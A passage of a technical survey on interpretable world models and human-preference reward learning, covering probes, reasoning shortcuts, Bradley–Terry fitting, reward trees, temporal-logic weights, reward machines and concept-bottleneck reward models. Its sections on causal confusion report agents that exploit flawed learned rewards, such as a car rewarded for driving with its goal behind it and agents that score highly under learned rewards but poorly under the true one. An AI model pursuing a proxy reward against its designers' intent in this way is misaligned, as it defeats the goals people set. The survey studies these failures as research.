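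A person can follow the plan because the autoencoder turns each step back into a picture, but the bits themselves usually have no obvious meaning. Suppose a scene contains a door and a lamp, and a network encodes it in two bits. The first is 1 if the door is open. The second is 1 if exactly one of "the door is open" and "the lamp is on" is true. Each scene has its own code. Switching the lamp flips the second bit, and opening or closing the door flips both. A planner can use these rules easily, but a person has to combine both bits to tell whether the lamp is on. With dozens of bits, such combinations can become impossible to follow.

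The fuller account of LatPlan, *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), assumes a deterministic environment that the agent can fully observe. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) points out that an agent cannot directly interpret or execute a plan expressed in LatPlan's bits. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) also encodes images as bits but doesn't reconstruct them. Because it trains an encoder and a predictor together, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. Extra penalties during training prevent this and make the code informative, but they do not give its bits names.

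Physical laws pose the same problem with continuous variables. A good equation requires good variables, but it is hard to tell which variables are good without knowing the equation. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, address this by improving both in turn. One language-model agent extracts variables from a video, a second fits equations to them by the same thresholding method as SINDy, a third simulates the equations to test them, and a fourth decides what to change in the next round. When the video shows no distinct objects, an autoencoder supplies the variables $z$, and its training minimises

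$$L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\,\lVert \dot z - f(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the error in reconstructing the video, $\dot z$ is the measured rate of change, and $f$ is the equation from the previous round. The second part favours variables that follow a simple law over ones that also capture uneven lighting.

For moving objects, Pixel2Phys uses an existing image-segmentation program to find each object and takes the coordinates of its centre as variables, so these variables have a clear meaning from the start. On simulated videos of five kinds of motion, it fitted equations to 200 steps and predicted the next 1,000 with an $R^2$ of at least 0.988. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) An autoencoder followed by SINDy scored at most 0.36. Pixel2Phys found all the true terms in four of the five cases. In the fifth, a glider, its equation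 scored 0.9995 despite containing three wrong terms, so here too accurate prediction did not guarantee the right law.

The evidence for the autoencoder version is weaker. Pixel2Phys reproduced six real videos of swirling fluids and chemical reactions with less error than neural models, but it was tested on the same frames it was trained on, and its variables remained unnamed. Its equations also have no term for an agent's actions, so they would need extending before a planner could use them.

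### Reading concepts out of a black box

Developers can also leave the model neural and train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a named quantity from the network's internal numbers. Probes need labelled examples, but they don't alter the model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two neural world models of the video game Breakout. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the internal numbers, predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other. For the vertical position, the $R^2$ was only 0.58 and 0.57. The probe predicted the paddle's position almost perfectly, but a probe on the raw pixels did too, so this result reveals little about the models.

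A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To check, Zhang pushed one model's internal state along the direction the probe had found, and larger pushes changed its predictions more. This suggests that the model uses the information, but the test measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tests presence and use separately, and reports that forecasts may not depend on a physical parameter that a probe can read, or may depend on one that no linear probe can find.

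Probes also have to work on imagined states to explain a plan. Andreoni and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise their six concepts in LeWorldModel's vectors. The table shows F1 scores for the agent's position and the door, the two concepts that change during an episode of Two Rooms.

| Model and number of training trajectories | Real image | After 10 imagined steps | After 40 imagined steps |
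|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM, 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LeWorldModel with probe, 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CGWM, 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LeWorldModel with probe, 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On single images, the black box with a probe was as readable as the symbolic model. The black box's scores fell during rollouts because errors in its learned predictions build up, whereas CGWM applies exact rules. The original LeWorldModel, which uses one vector for the whole image, scored 0.90 on real images and zero after ten imagined steps, even with 3,200 trajectories.

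Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in three neural world models on simple control tasks. They compared each imagined state with the one the encoder produced from the real observation at the same moment. For TD-MPC2, given images of a cart-pole, the $R^2$ between the two was only 0.30 after ten steps. Part of the problem was that a single image doesn't show velocity, and supplying the true velocities at the start raised the $R^2$ to 0.81. In a separate demonstration, they added noise to a perfect simulator's transitions, and the probes still scored perfectly because they examined only the encoded states.

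Models with similar probe scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models tested on pushing a T-shaped block into place differed by less than 0.03 in probe $R^2$, but their success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

### Correcting a black box from the inside

A person who finds an error in a model's internal state may want to correct it. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such corrections last by editing a model's internal state during a single prediction, then letting the model continue alone for eight steps. It tested three neural world models on each of three tasks.

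They began with an ideal correction, which replaces the internal values with those the model computes from the real observation. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. The ideal correction improved later predictions on average in all nine combinations, but in five of them the benefit shrank as the rollout went on.

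A user who inspects an imagined future has no real observation to copy from, so Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods that estimate the correction from training examples, two of them based on probes. Most had small effects, and the ideal correction beat the best of them in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. In Crafter, probe-based edits ranged from a lasting gain of 2.06 percentage points in one model to a loss of 1.06 points in another. Across all ten methods and nine combinations, 25 of the 90 cases showed a benefit on validation data but harm on new test data.

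A correction lasts only if it reaches the part of the state that carries information forward. In DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, that part is the recurrent memory. In DIAMOND, which generates images directly, it is mostly the newest frame. One editing method did better by the end of a 24-step test in six of the nine combinations when it was trained on its effects over the next four steps instead of its immediate effect. CGWM needs none of this because, if a person changes "door closed" to "door open", its rules carry the change into every later state.

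### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Naming a concept in advance does not guarantee that the network will learn what the name means. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The training data record only whether the car should have stopped. A network that labels pedestrians "red light" and red lights "pedestrian" therefore satisfies the rule every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that the error becomes apparent only when a later task uses the same concepts.

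Suppose engineers add a rule that the car may drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

| On the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | **Go** | **Stop** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

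The car's explanations are wrong even before the rule changes, because it would report that it stopped for a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian. The rules are readable, but they don't describe what the reader thinks they do. CGWM's result with the changed door depended on avoiding this problem, because the new rules reused the old concepts.

A network can also satisfy a constraint trivially. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy an "if–then" rule by always making the "if" part false. CGWM's gradient block is meant to prevent the same failure.

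Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules and the data. Suppose a network must learn to read handwritten digits but is given only the sum of each pair of images. If its training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore also 4, because 4 + 5 = 9. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore also 2. With limited data, a network can make stranger errors. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads every pair with a sum of 10 as an 8 and a 2.

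Something similar may explain why CGWM succeeded. Its constraints link every cell to the agent's movements, and its encoder processes each cell separately, so it cannot mix up one object's position with another's. Without the fourth training term, seven of ten runs on Ice Slider with the full training set still satisfied the constraints, and in all seven the encoder recognised the concepts perfectly. This suggests that the rules allowed few shortcuts in that game. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts could appear with less complete rules.

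The most obvious remedy is to label the concepts directly, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead uses a small set of labelled examples for each concept and classifies new images by their similarity to those examples. Engineers can also add rules, for instance that a red and a green light never appear together, or train the network on several tasks that share concepts. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input prevents it from merging two different objects into one concept, but it can still swap them. Renaming the concepts after training can undo a swap but cannot separate merged concepts.

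Some tools detect shortcuts without removing them. Before anyone trains a model, a program called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when constraints rule out every meaning except the intended one. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) grounds the symbols of tasks that unfold over time, and includes an algorithm for finding the shortcuts that such tasks cannot rule out. Another method, bears, trains several networks to solve the same task with different concepts. A concept is probably sound if all the networks agree on it. If they disagree, the system can report low confidence or ask a person for a label.

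Most successes come from digits and simple shapes. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, researchers had tried four of ten remedies, including direct labels, on a set of real dashcam images, and none prevented every shortcut.

The problem grows when the rules are also unknown. People had supplied either the symbols, as for OHCAM and the code-writing systems, or the rules, as for CGWM, and the system learned the other. A system that learns both from images can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still predict correctly. Marconato and colleagues report that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that they also affect models that base a score or a label on learned concepts. Labelling the concepts helps a system recognise them, but the system may still learn the wrong rules.

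## Can human preferences be learned as a readable reward function?

An engineer can check a transition model by comparing its predictions with what happens next, but can't directly measure what people want. SINDy-RL's fitted reward approximated a quantity that the simulator computes, whereas developers modelling human preferences have only people's judgements to work from.

Researchers could ask people to score each trajectory, but most show two trajectories and ask which is better. Bewley and colleagues cite experiments in which people found comparing easier than scoring and gave more consistent answers, partly because they didn't have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

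### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods assume that people choose according to a hidden reward function and sometimes make mistakes. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If trajectories A and B have returns $G_A$ and $G_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)/\beta}}.$$

Each return is normally the plain sum of the rewards, without discounting. The number $\beta$ sets how often people make mistakes.

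Suppose the drone from the earlier example, 32 metres behind its target, descends once and then flies level. Its rewards are −6 and −3, for a return of −9. Flying level twice instead gives rewards of −9 and −6, for a return of −15. The returns differ by 6, so with $\beta = 3$ a person prefers the first flight with probability 0.88. This probability falls to 0.73 with $\beta = 6$, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

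In practice, developers know the choices and have to find the rewards. They adjust the reward function to minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over all recorded choices, which is the standard training loss according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). With $\beta = 3$, the pair of flights adds 0.13 to the sum if the person chose the first flight and 2.13 if they chose the second. A few surprising choices can therefore change the reward function a lot.

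Comparisons between flights provide information only about the difference in their returns. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the returns of two equally long flights by the same amount, so the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other doesn't change. A reader can therefore judge whether a learned reward of −2 is good or bad only by comparing it with the other learned rewards.

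The formula also assumes that people make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones. For choices without errors, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes an alternative that finds the reward function by linear programming, a standard way of optimising under linear constraints.

Another difficulty arises when the choices come from several people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model is what economists call a binary logit model, and that pooling many people's choices does not recover a neutral "human preference". For example, if two-thirds of the raters always prefer close pursuit and one-third always prefer to hang back, the pooled model predicts close pursuit with probability 2/3. This corresponds to a difference in return of only $0.69\beta$, a mild preference that none of the raters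 has.

### Weighted sums, trees and neural networks

The Bradley–Terry formula works with any type of reward function, so developers have to decide how much the function should be able to express.

A linear reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as $w_1 d + w_2 h$ for the drone's distance and altitude. It is easy to read, but no choice of weights can make 20 metres the best distance. If $w_1$ is negative, the reward keeps rising as the drone gets closer, even if it is about to collide. Developers could add the feature $|d - 20|, but they would then be setting the preferred distance by hand instead of learning it.

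Deep neural networks have been the usual choice for learning reward functions from human preferences since Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. They can represent almost any reward function, but people cannot read the functions they learn.

A decision tree falls between the two. Its tests divide the possible situations into boxes, called leaves, and every step in the same leaf receives the same reward. A tree can exactly represent a sudden penalty below 50 metres, but it can only approximate a gradual slope, using a series of leaves with different rewards.

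A decision tree's rewards jump when a threshold moves, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train the tree. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) studies trees with smoother tests. The best-documented method keeps ordinary tests and builds the tree in stages.

### Growing a reward tree

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced the method, and Bewley and colleagues revised it the same year. The revised algorithm first treats each trajectory as a single item and uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the returns that best explain the comparisons, so trajectories that are often preferred get high returns. It then rescales the returns so that they all have the same sign and their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length.

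Next, the algorithm has to divide each return among the steps. It cannot tell which steps the person liked, so it gives every step an equal share. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i / T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the estimated return of trajectory $i$, $T_i$ is its length, and $n_{il}$ is the number of its steps in leaf $l$.

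Suppose two ten-step trajectories have returns of 10 and 2, so their steps are worth 1.0 and 0.2 each. If the first spends six steps in a leaf and the second spends two, the reward of that leaf is

$$\frac{6 \times 1.0 + 2 \times 0.2}{8} = 0.8.$$

If all the other steps fall in a second leaf, that leaf's reward is (4 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.2) / 12, or about 0.47. The tree then predicts returns of 6.7 and 5.3 for the two trajectories. It keeps their order but reduces the gap from 8 to 1.3, because both trajectories visit both leaves.

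More tests can separate them better. The algorithm considers splitting each leaf on each feature, at every midpoint between values that occur in the data. It adds the split that leaves the fewest comparisons predicted in the wrong direction, and repeats until no single split helps or the tree has 100 leaves. Bewley and Lecue's original version chose the split that made the shares within each leaf most similar, which is faster to compute but less directly related to predicting what people prefer.

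Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree by removing one test at a time, always the one whose removal does the least harm, until a single leaf remains. It then selects the version that best balances wrong predictions against a small penalty for each leaf. Pruning can shrink a tree even without the penalty, because a test that helped when the algorithm added it may have become unnecessary.

After each episode, the evaluator compares the agent's new trajectory with a few of its earlier ones. The algorithm then rebuilds the tree from scratch, and the agent uses the new tree in the next episode. When the researchers extended the existing tree instead, it kept poor early splits.

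### Three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees on the jet chase and landing tasks mentioned earlier (Chase and Land) and on a third task, Follow. In Follow, the jet must turn and join another flying in a straight line. For each task, the agent received 1,000 comparisons over 200 trajectories, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

A written formula for each task, rather than a person, made these comparisons by picking the trajectory with the higher return. The agent never saw the formula. The formula also allowed the researchers to measure success with a regret ratio, which is 0 if an agent using the learned reward scores as well under the formula as an agent given the formula itself, and 1 if it scores no better than an agent acting at random. The table shows medians over the ten repeats.

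| Task | Terms in the formula | Neural network | Tree | Tree with the original way of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | 4 | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 15 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees had about 20 leaves. They lost a little performance on Chase and Land and more on Follow. The new splitting method helped on every task. A negative ratio means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the formula. The researchers suggest that a learned reward can guide the agent more helpfully during a task.

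The formula for Follow is a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The other two formulas contain thresholds and other features that suit trees better. Bewley and colleagues therefore suspect that the trees' disadvantage shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

Performance held up as random errors were added to the comparisons, until about 20% of the answers were wrong. It also didn't drop much with only a quarter of the comparisons or trajectories. Trees were at least as robust as networks. This is encouraging, but random errors are easier to average out than a consistent bias or a disagreement between two pilots.

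### What the tree revealed

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves and used all four features in the task's formula. Across the recorded steps, its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the formula's.

The tree included the altitude limit at exactly 50, but not the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so its distance tests could not reward the agent more for being at 20 than at 40. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few comparisons depended on this difference, and that deliberately choosing which pairs to compare could help.

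The tree also tested features that the formula doesn't use, such as how fast the gap was changing. These weren't necessarily harmful, since penalising a growing gap pushes the agent towards its target, and this tree's regret ratio was slightly below zero. The tree therefore scored well without capturing the formula, and someone had to read it to find out which parts were missing.

A reader can also trace a leaf's reward back to the data. The leaf for flight below the altitude limit contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory visited this leaf and the other visited the neighbouring leaf instead. The formula ranked the second trajectory higher every time. Another leaf gave high reward to flight at a distance of more than 73, which makes little sense in a chase. It contained a single step, from the eighth-best trajectory in the data. That step had received an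 equal share of the credit for the success of the whole flight.

In their 2023 follow-up, Bewley and colleagues report the same regret ratios and describe the system in more detail. They chose 30 features with the help of engineers who had worked on aerospace simulation and control. They trained the transition model's five neural networks on 100,000 random steps before the experiment and then left them unchanged, so any improvement in the agent's flying came from the reward or from luck in the search.

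They also propose fitting a separate tree to each expert and comparing the trees to find biases and disagreements. This would avoid learning a pooled preference that no individual expert holds. They had not yet collected comparisons from real pilots.

### Comparisons from real people

Bewley and Lecue did use real people, though on simpler tasks and with the original version of the method. Sixty-two participants compared recorded trajectories from four simulations. The researchers used 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which they estimate one person could make in about an hour.

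The method worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. On these tasks, agents with the learned trees did only slightly worse than agents whose trees came from comparisons generated by a formula. The method failed for crossing a maze with lava to reach food and driving a small car to a goal. The easier participants found a task to judge, the better the method did on it.

Reading the reward tree showed why agents failed. In the maze, one leaf gave high reward to the entire upper third, so the agent crossed most of the maze and then had no reason to continue to the food. Most recorded trajectories that entered the upper third had gone on to reach the food. Because the algorithm gave every step in a trajectory equal credit, it couldn't identify which part people had liked.

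In a second experiment, one person compared trajectories while the agent was learning. In the first lander run, the person made all the comparisons within 100 episodes. The resulting tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. The researchers then spread the same number of comparisons over more episodes. Because the person could now judge later behaviour, including crashes, the new tree penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the agent slowed down before it landed.

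### Mistaking a coincidence for the goal

The driving task shows the problem most clearly. The car always started facing right, and the goal appeared at a random position. Goals straight ahead were easiest to reach, so most successful trajectories stayed in a narrow corridor. The tree learned to penalise leaving that corridor and to reward facing away from the goal. Some agents drove straight ahead with the goal behind them and still received a high reward from the tree.

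Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the behaviour people want. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can confuse running right with getting the coin.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons that predicted new comparisons about as accurately as those in the training data. But agents trained to maximize the learned rewards performed very poorly under the true reward, and the learned rewards consistently scored these agents higher than agents trained on the true reward. The models' inputs included every feature behind the preferences, so missing information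 did not cause the failure.

Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal this problem because the held-out trajectories contain the same coincidences. These coincidences stop holding only when an agent pursues the learned reward and reaches situations that nobody compared.

To remedy this, Bewley and Lecue recommend balancing the recorded trajectories, for instance by including more cars that start facing away from the goal, or collecting comparisons while the agent learns. The second approach works only if the evaluator sees the misbehaviour before the comparisons run out, as the lander example showed.

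Bewley and colleagues cite evidence that larger reward models are more prone to causal confusion, in which a model relies on coincidental correlations, and give this as one reason for pruning. Their 17-leaf tree still contained irrelevant features, so pruning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Evaluators can also explain their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people attach reason labels to the trajectory they prefer, and a neural network learns to predict both the preference and the reasons. A person who marks "reached the goal" gives the network evidence that the corridor was not the reason for the preference. This helps only if the list of labels includes the real reason. People still can't read the learned reward function.

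Readability can help people notice causal confusion, though it doesn't prevent it. Anyone who knows the driving task can see that a reward for facing away from the goal is wrong. A reader might have more trouble noticing that the jet's closing speed was irrelevant to the formula, because it sounds reasonable.

### Who chooses the features?

A reward tree can only test the features that people give it. In the jet experiments, the 30 features included every variable in the three formulas, so a perfect reward was possible in principle. Real pilots may care about something that isn't on the list. The tree would then use the nearest available feature instead, even if it were trained on unlimited comparisons. Readers would see a clear rule and couldn't tell from it that the feature was a substitute.

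The comparison with neural networks doesn't settle how much this matters, because Bewley and colleagues changed only the form of the reward model. The networks used the same features and couldn't learn better ones from raw data.

Hand-chosen features are defensible because someone has to choose the vocabulary of any readable model, and one list can serve several tasks. The engineers deliberately avoided features that suited only one of the three tasks. Learning a tree also involves selecting features from the list, and a reader can check which were selected. In Bewley and Lecue's experiments with people, for example, no tree tested an action, so every reward depended on the state alone. Four small simulations can't show whether that is generally true. Developers could instead use named concepts learned from images, but a concept that didn't match its name would make the reward misleading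 too.

A reward tree also scores each step separately, so it cannot express "find the target before following it" unless a feature records whether the drone has already found the target. Some researchers therefore describe preferences over whole trajectories.

### Preferences in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic can state requirements such as "the altitude is always at least 50, and the gap is eventually no more than 25". It also scores the margin by which a trajectory meets or misses a requirement. The score is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For "always", the score is the smallest margin at any time, for "eventually" it is the largest, and for "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' scores.

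*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) starts from an expert-written formula and learns only the weights that multiply the scores of the formula's parts.

| Flight | Altitude margin | Gap margin | Score with equal weights | Score with altitude weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 5 | −4 | −16 |

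With equal weights, B ranks above A. If a person prefers A, which flies lower but gets closer, raising the altitude weight to 4 puts A first. Flight C breaks the altitude limit, and no choice of weights can make up for that, because the weights are always positive and cannot change the sign of a score. Unlike Bradley–Terry training, this method therefore guarantees that a flight that meets the requirement ranks above one that doesn't, even if the person prefers the unsafe flight.

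The example also shows that the weights are easy to misread. Once a flight meets the requirement, a larger weight on one part of an "and" makes that part less likely to have the smallest value, so it influences the score less.

Finding the weights is difficult because nested parts of a formula multiply several weights together. Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so they first remove the parts of the formula that cannot affect a given trajectory's score. A standard solver can then search for the weights that order the most pairs correctly.

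In a simulated navigation task with only five comparisons, reversing a single answer changed the robot's route. In a test on real data, the researchers fitted a formula to the results of three Formula 1 races at Monza and used it to predict the order of the cars in the 2025 race. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. It put 85.3% of pairs in the right order when cars that didn't start or finish were included, compared with an average of 78.8% for weights from a random search. Without those cars, the figures were 81.7% and 82.5%, so the better solver made little difference in that comparison. Race results also rank cars by speed, so they don't test how well the method captures anyone's preferences.

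The expert's formula matters at least as much as the weights. Without the part about lap times, accuracy on all cars rose to 90.2% for the training races but fell to 64.7% for the new race. Writing the formula by hand excludes features the expert considers irrelevant, but it didn't stop the weights from fitting coincidences in past races.

A formula may also be unable to express a preference, whatever its weights. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) examined the requirement that two quantities are both at least zero. For one set of four trajectories that all met it, changing the weights could produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" made all 24 possible, because each copy had its own weights, and it left the logical meaning unchanged. Joining the copies with "and" didn't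 help. A person who gets an apparently contradictory fit may therefore need a different formula rather than more comparisons, though the extra copies make the formula harder to read.

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) learns how people rank different temporal goals instead of using a fixed formula.

### Reward machines

A reward machine can track an agent's progress through a task with stages. It is a small diagram of states, separate from the states of the environment. Events in the environment, such as picking up an object, move the machine between states, and each move has a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also includes an initial state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure in its definition.

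*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the example of delivering mail to an office. With a final state added, the main moves are these:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail yet | The robot reaches the office | No mail yet | 0 |
| No mail yet | The robot picks up the mail | Has the mail | 0 |
| Has the mail | The robot reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |

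Reaching the office earns a reward only if the robot has picked up the mail first. If the agent observes only its position, no reward function based on the current step alone can express this rule. The machine's state records whether the mail has been picked up, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning work once the agent uses both its position and the machine's state.

A person can write such a machine by hand. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to learn one from comparisons, using an algorithm called REMAP. REMAP asks a teacher which of two sequences of events is better, or whether they are equal. Suppose the teacher rates "mail" the same as doing nothing, but prefers "mail, office" to "office" alone. Reaching the office is worth more after picking up the mail, so picking up the mail must have moved the machine to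 a new state.

REMAP treats the value of each sequence as an unknown and records the teacher's answers as equations and inequalities. Once these constraints determine a consistent set of states and moves, REMAP fills in numbers that satisfy the constraints and proposes a complete machine. The teacher either accepts it or returns a sequence that the machine gets wrong, along with the correct value. For a machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible reward values, Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP needs at most $n + k - 1$ proposals and finds the smallest correct machine. The mail example has three states and two values, so it needs at most four proposals.

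The REMAP experiments covered 14 tasks in two grid worlds, such as delivering coffee and mail or making tools in the right order. REMAP always found the correct reward machine when the teacher could check a proposal completely. When the teacher could only test random sequences, the chance of a correct result approached 100% as the number of tests grew.

These guarantees require a teacher that most people couldn't imitate. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that answered every question consistently and gave exact values with its corrections, not just preferences. On the trend that Hsiung and colleagues fitted, sorting 1,000 sequences would take about 1,460 comparisons. A single wrong answer could make the constraints contradictory or add a state that doesn't exist, and they leave inconsistent answers to future work. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, allows for mistakes.

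Later methods need less information from the teacher. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a reward machine from part of an optimal agent's behaviour, without access to its rewards or the machine's states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) works from recorded states. *RLAF* (2025) instead starts with an automaton, a state diagram similar to a reward machine, and uses it in place of a person to compare trajectories. The system then learns a reward from these comparisons. The automaton explains where the comparisons came from, but the agent pursues the learned reward, which may differ from the automaton.

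## Can the preference models behind language models be made readable?

Chatbot developers also learn preferences from comparisons, but people compare written answers instead of flights. Developers call the resulting preference model a reward model. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score instead of the next word. During training, the chatbot generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually don't need to learn a separate transition model, because the next state is the current text with the new word added to the end.

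An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of several thousand unnamed internal numbers. Researchers usually fit it to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Reward trees are hard to use here because text doesn't come with a list of features to test. As with concepts learned from images, developers can name the parts of the score before or after training.

### Ten named qualities

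A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts and computes its output from those concepts alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model with ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One small network estimates how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows each quality. Another uses the prompt to set the weight of each quality. The score is

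$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y).$$

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and verbosity a weight of −0.1 for a medical question. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another on correctness and 3 points higher on verbosity, its overall score is higher by 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. A reader can see that correctness produced the lead, but not why the second network set its weight at 0.6.

The concepts need labels of their own. For every pair of answers, someone has to decide which is more honest, which is more readable and so on, which adds ten labels to the one for the overall preference. Laguna and colleagues therefore buy only the labels that should teach the model most. They sample several versions of the model and compute, for each pair and concept, the probability $p$ that the first answer wins. The expected information gain is

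$$H(\text{average } p) - \text{average } H(p),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty.

| Possible label | $p$ in version 1 | $p$ in version 2 | $H$(average $p$) | Average $H(p)$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, first pair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Readability, second pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in both rows. The versions contradict each other on the first pair, so a label would show which one is wrong. For the second pair, both versions rate the answers as equally readable, so a label would not help distinguish between them. In five repeated experiments, this rule raised the accuracy of the concept predictions faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the labels with the most uncertain predictions barely helped. Accuracy on the overall preferences was about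 the same under every rule.

Laguna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, instead of people to label the concepts. They also computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten ratings, so the data fit the design by construction and can't show whether ten concepts capture what people prefer. The experiment included no ordinary reward model for comparison. ArmoRM, an earlier model that also combines attribute scores with weights that depend on the prompt, gives a rough idea of how much performance a readable design loses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, while Skywork, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 71.8. The two models had different training data, which may explain part of the gap.

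In a concept bottleneck, only the concepts can affect the score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) relaxes this rule by adding four readable measurements to an ordinary network: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it refuses the request. The best model reached an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking, while models that used only the text stayed below 0.74. The network's unnamed numbers still affect the score, so a reader can follow only part of it.

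### Thousands of features, named afterwards

SARM, Zhang and colleagues' reward model, uses a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a vector of a model's internal numbers into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Because few features can be active at once, researchers hope each will respond to a single idea. Zhang and colleagues build SARM in two stages.

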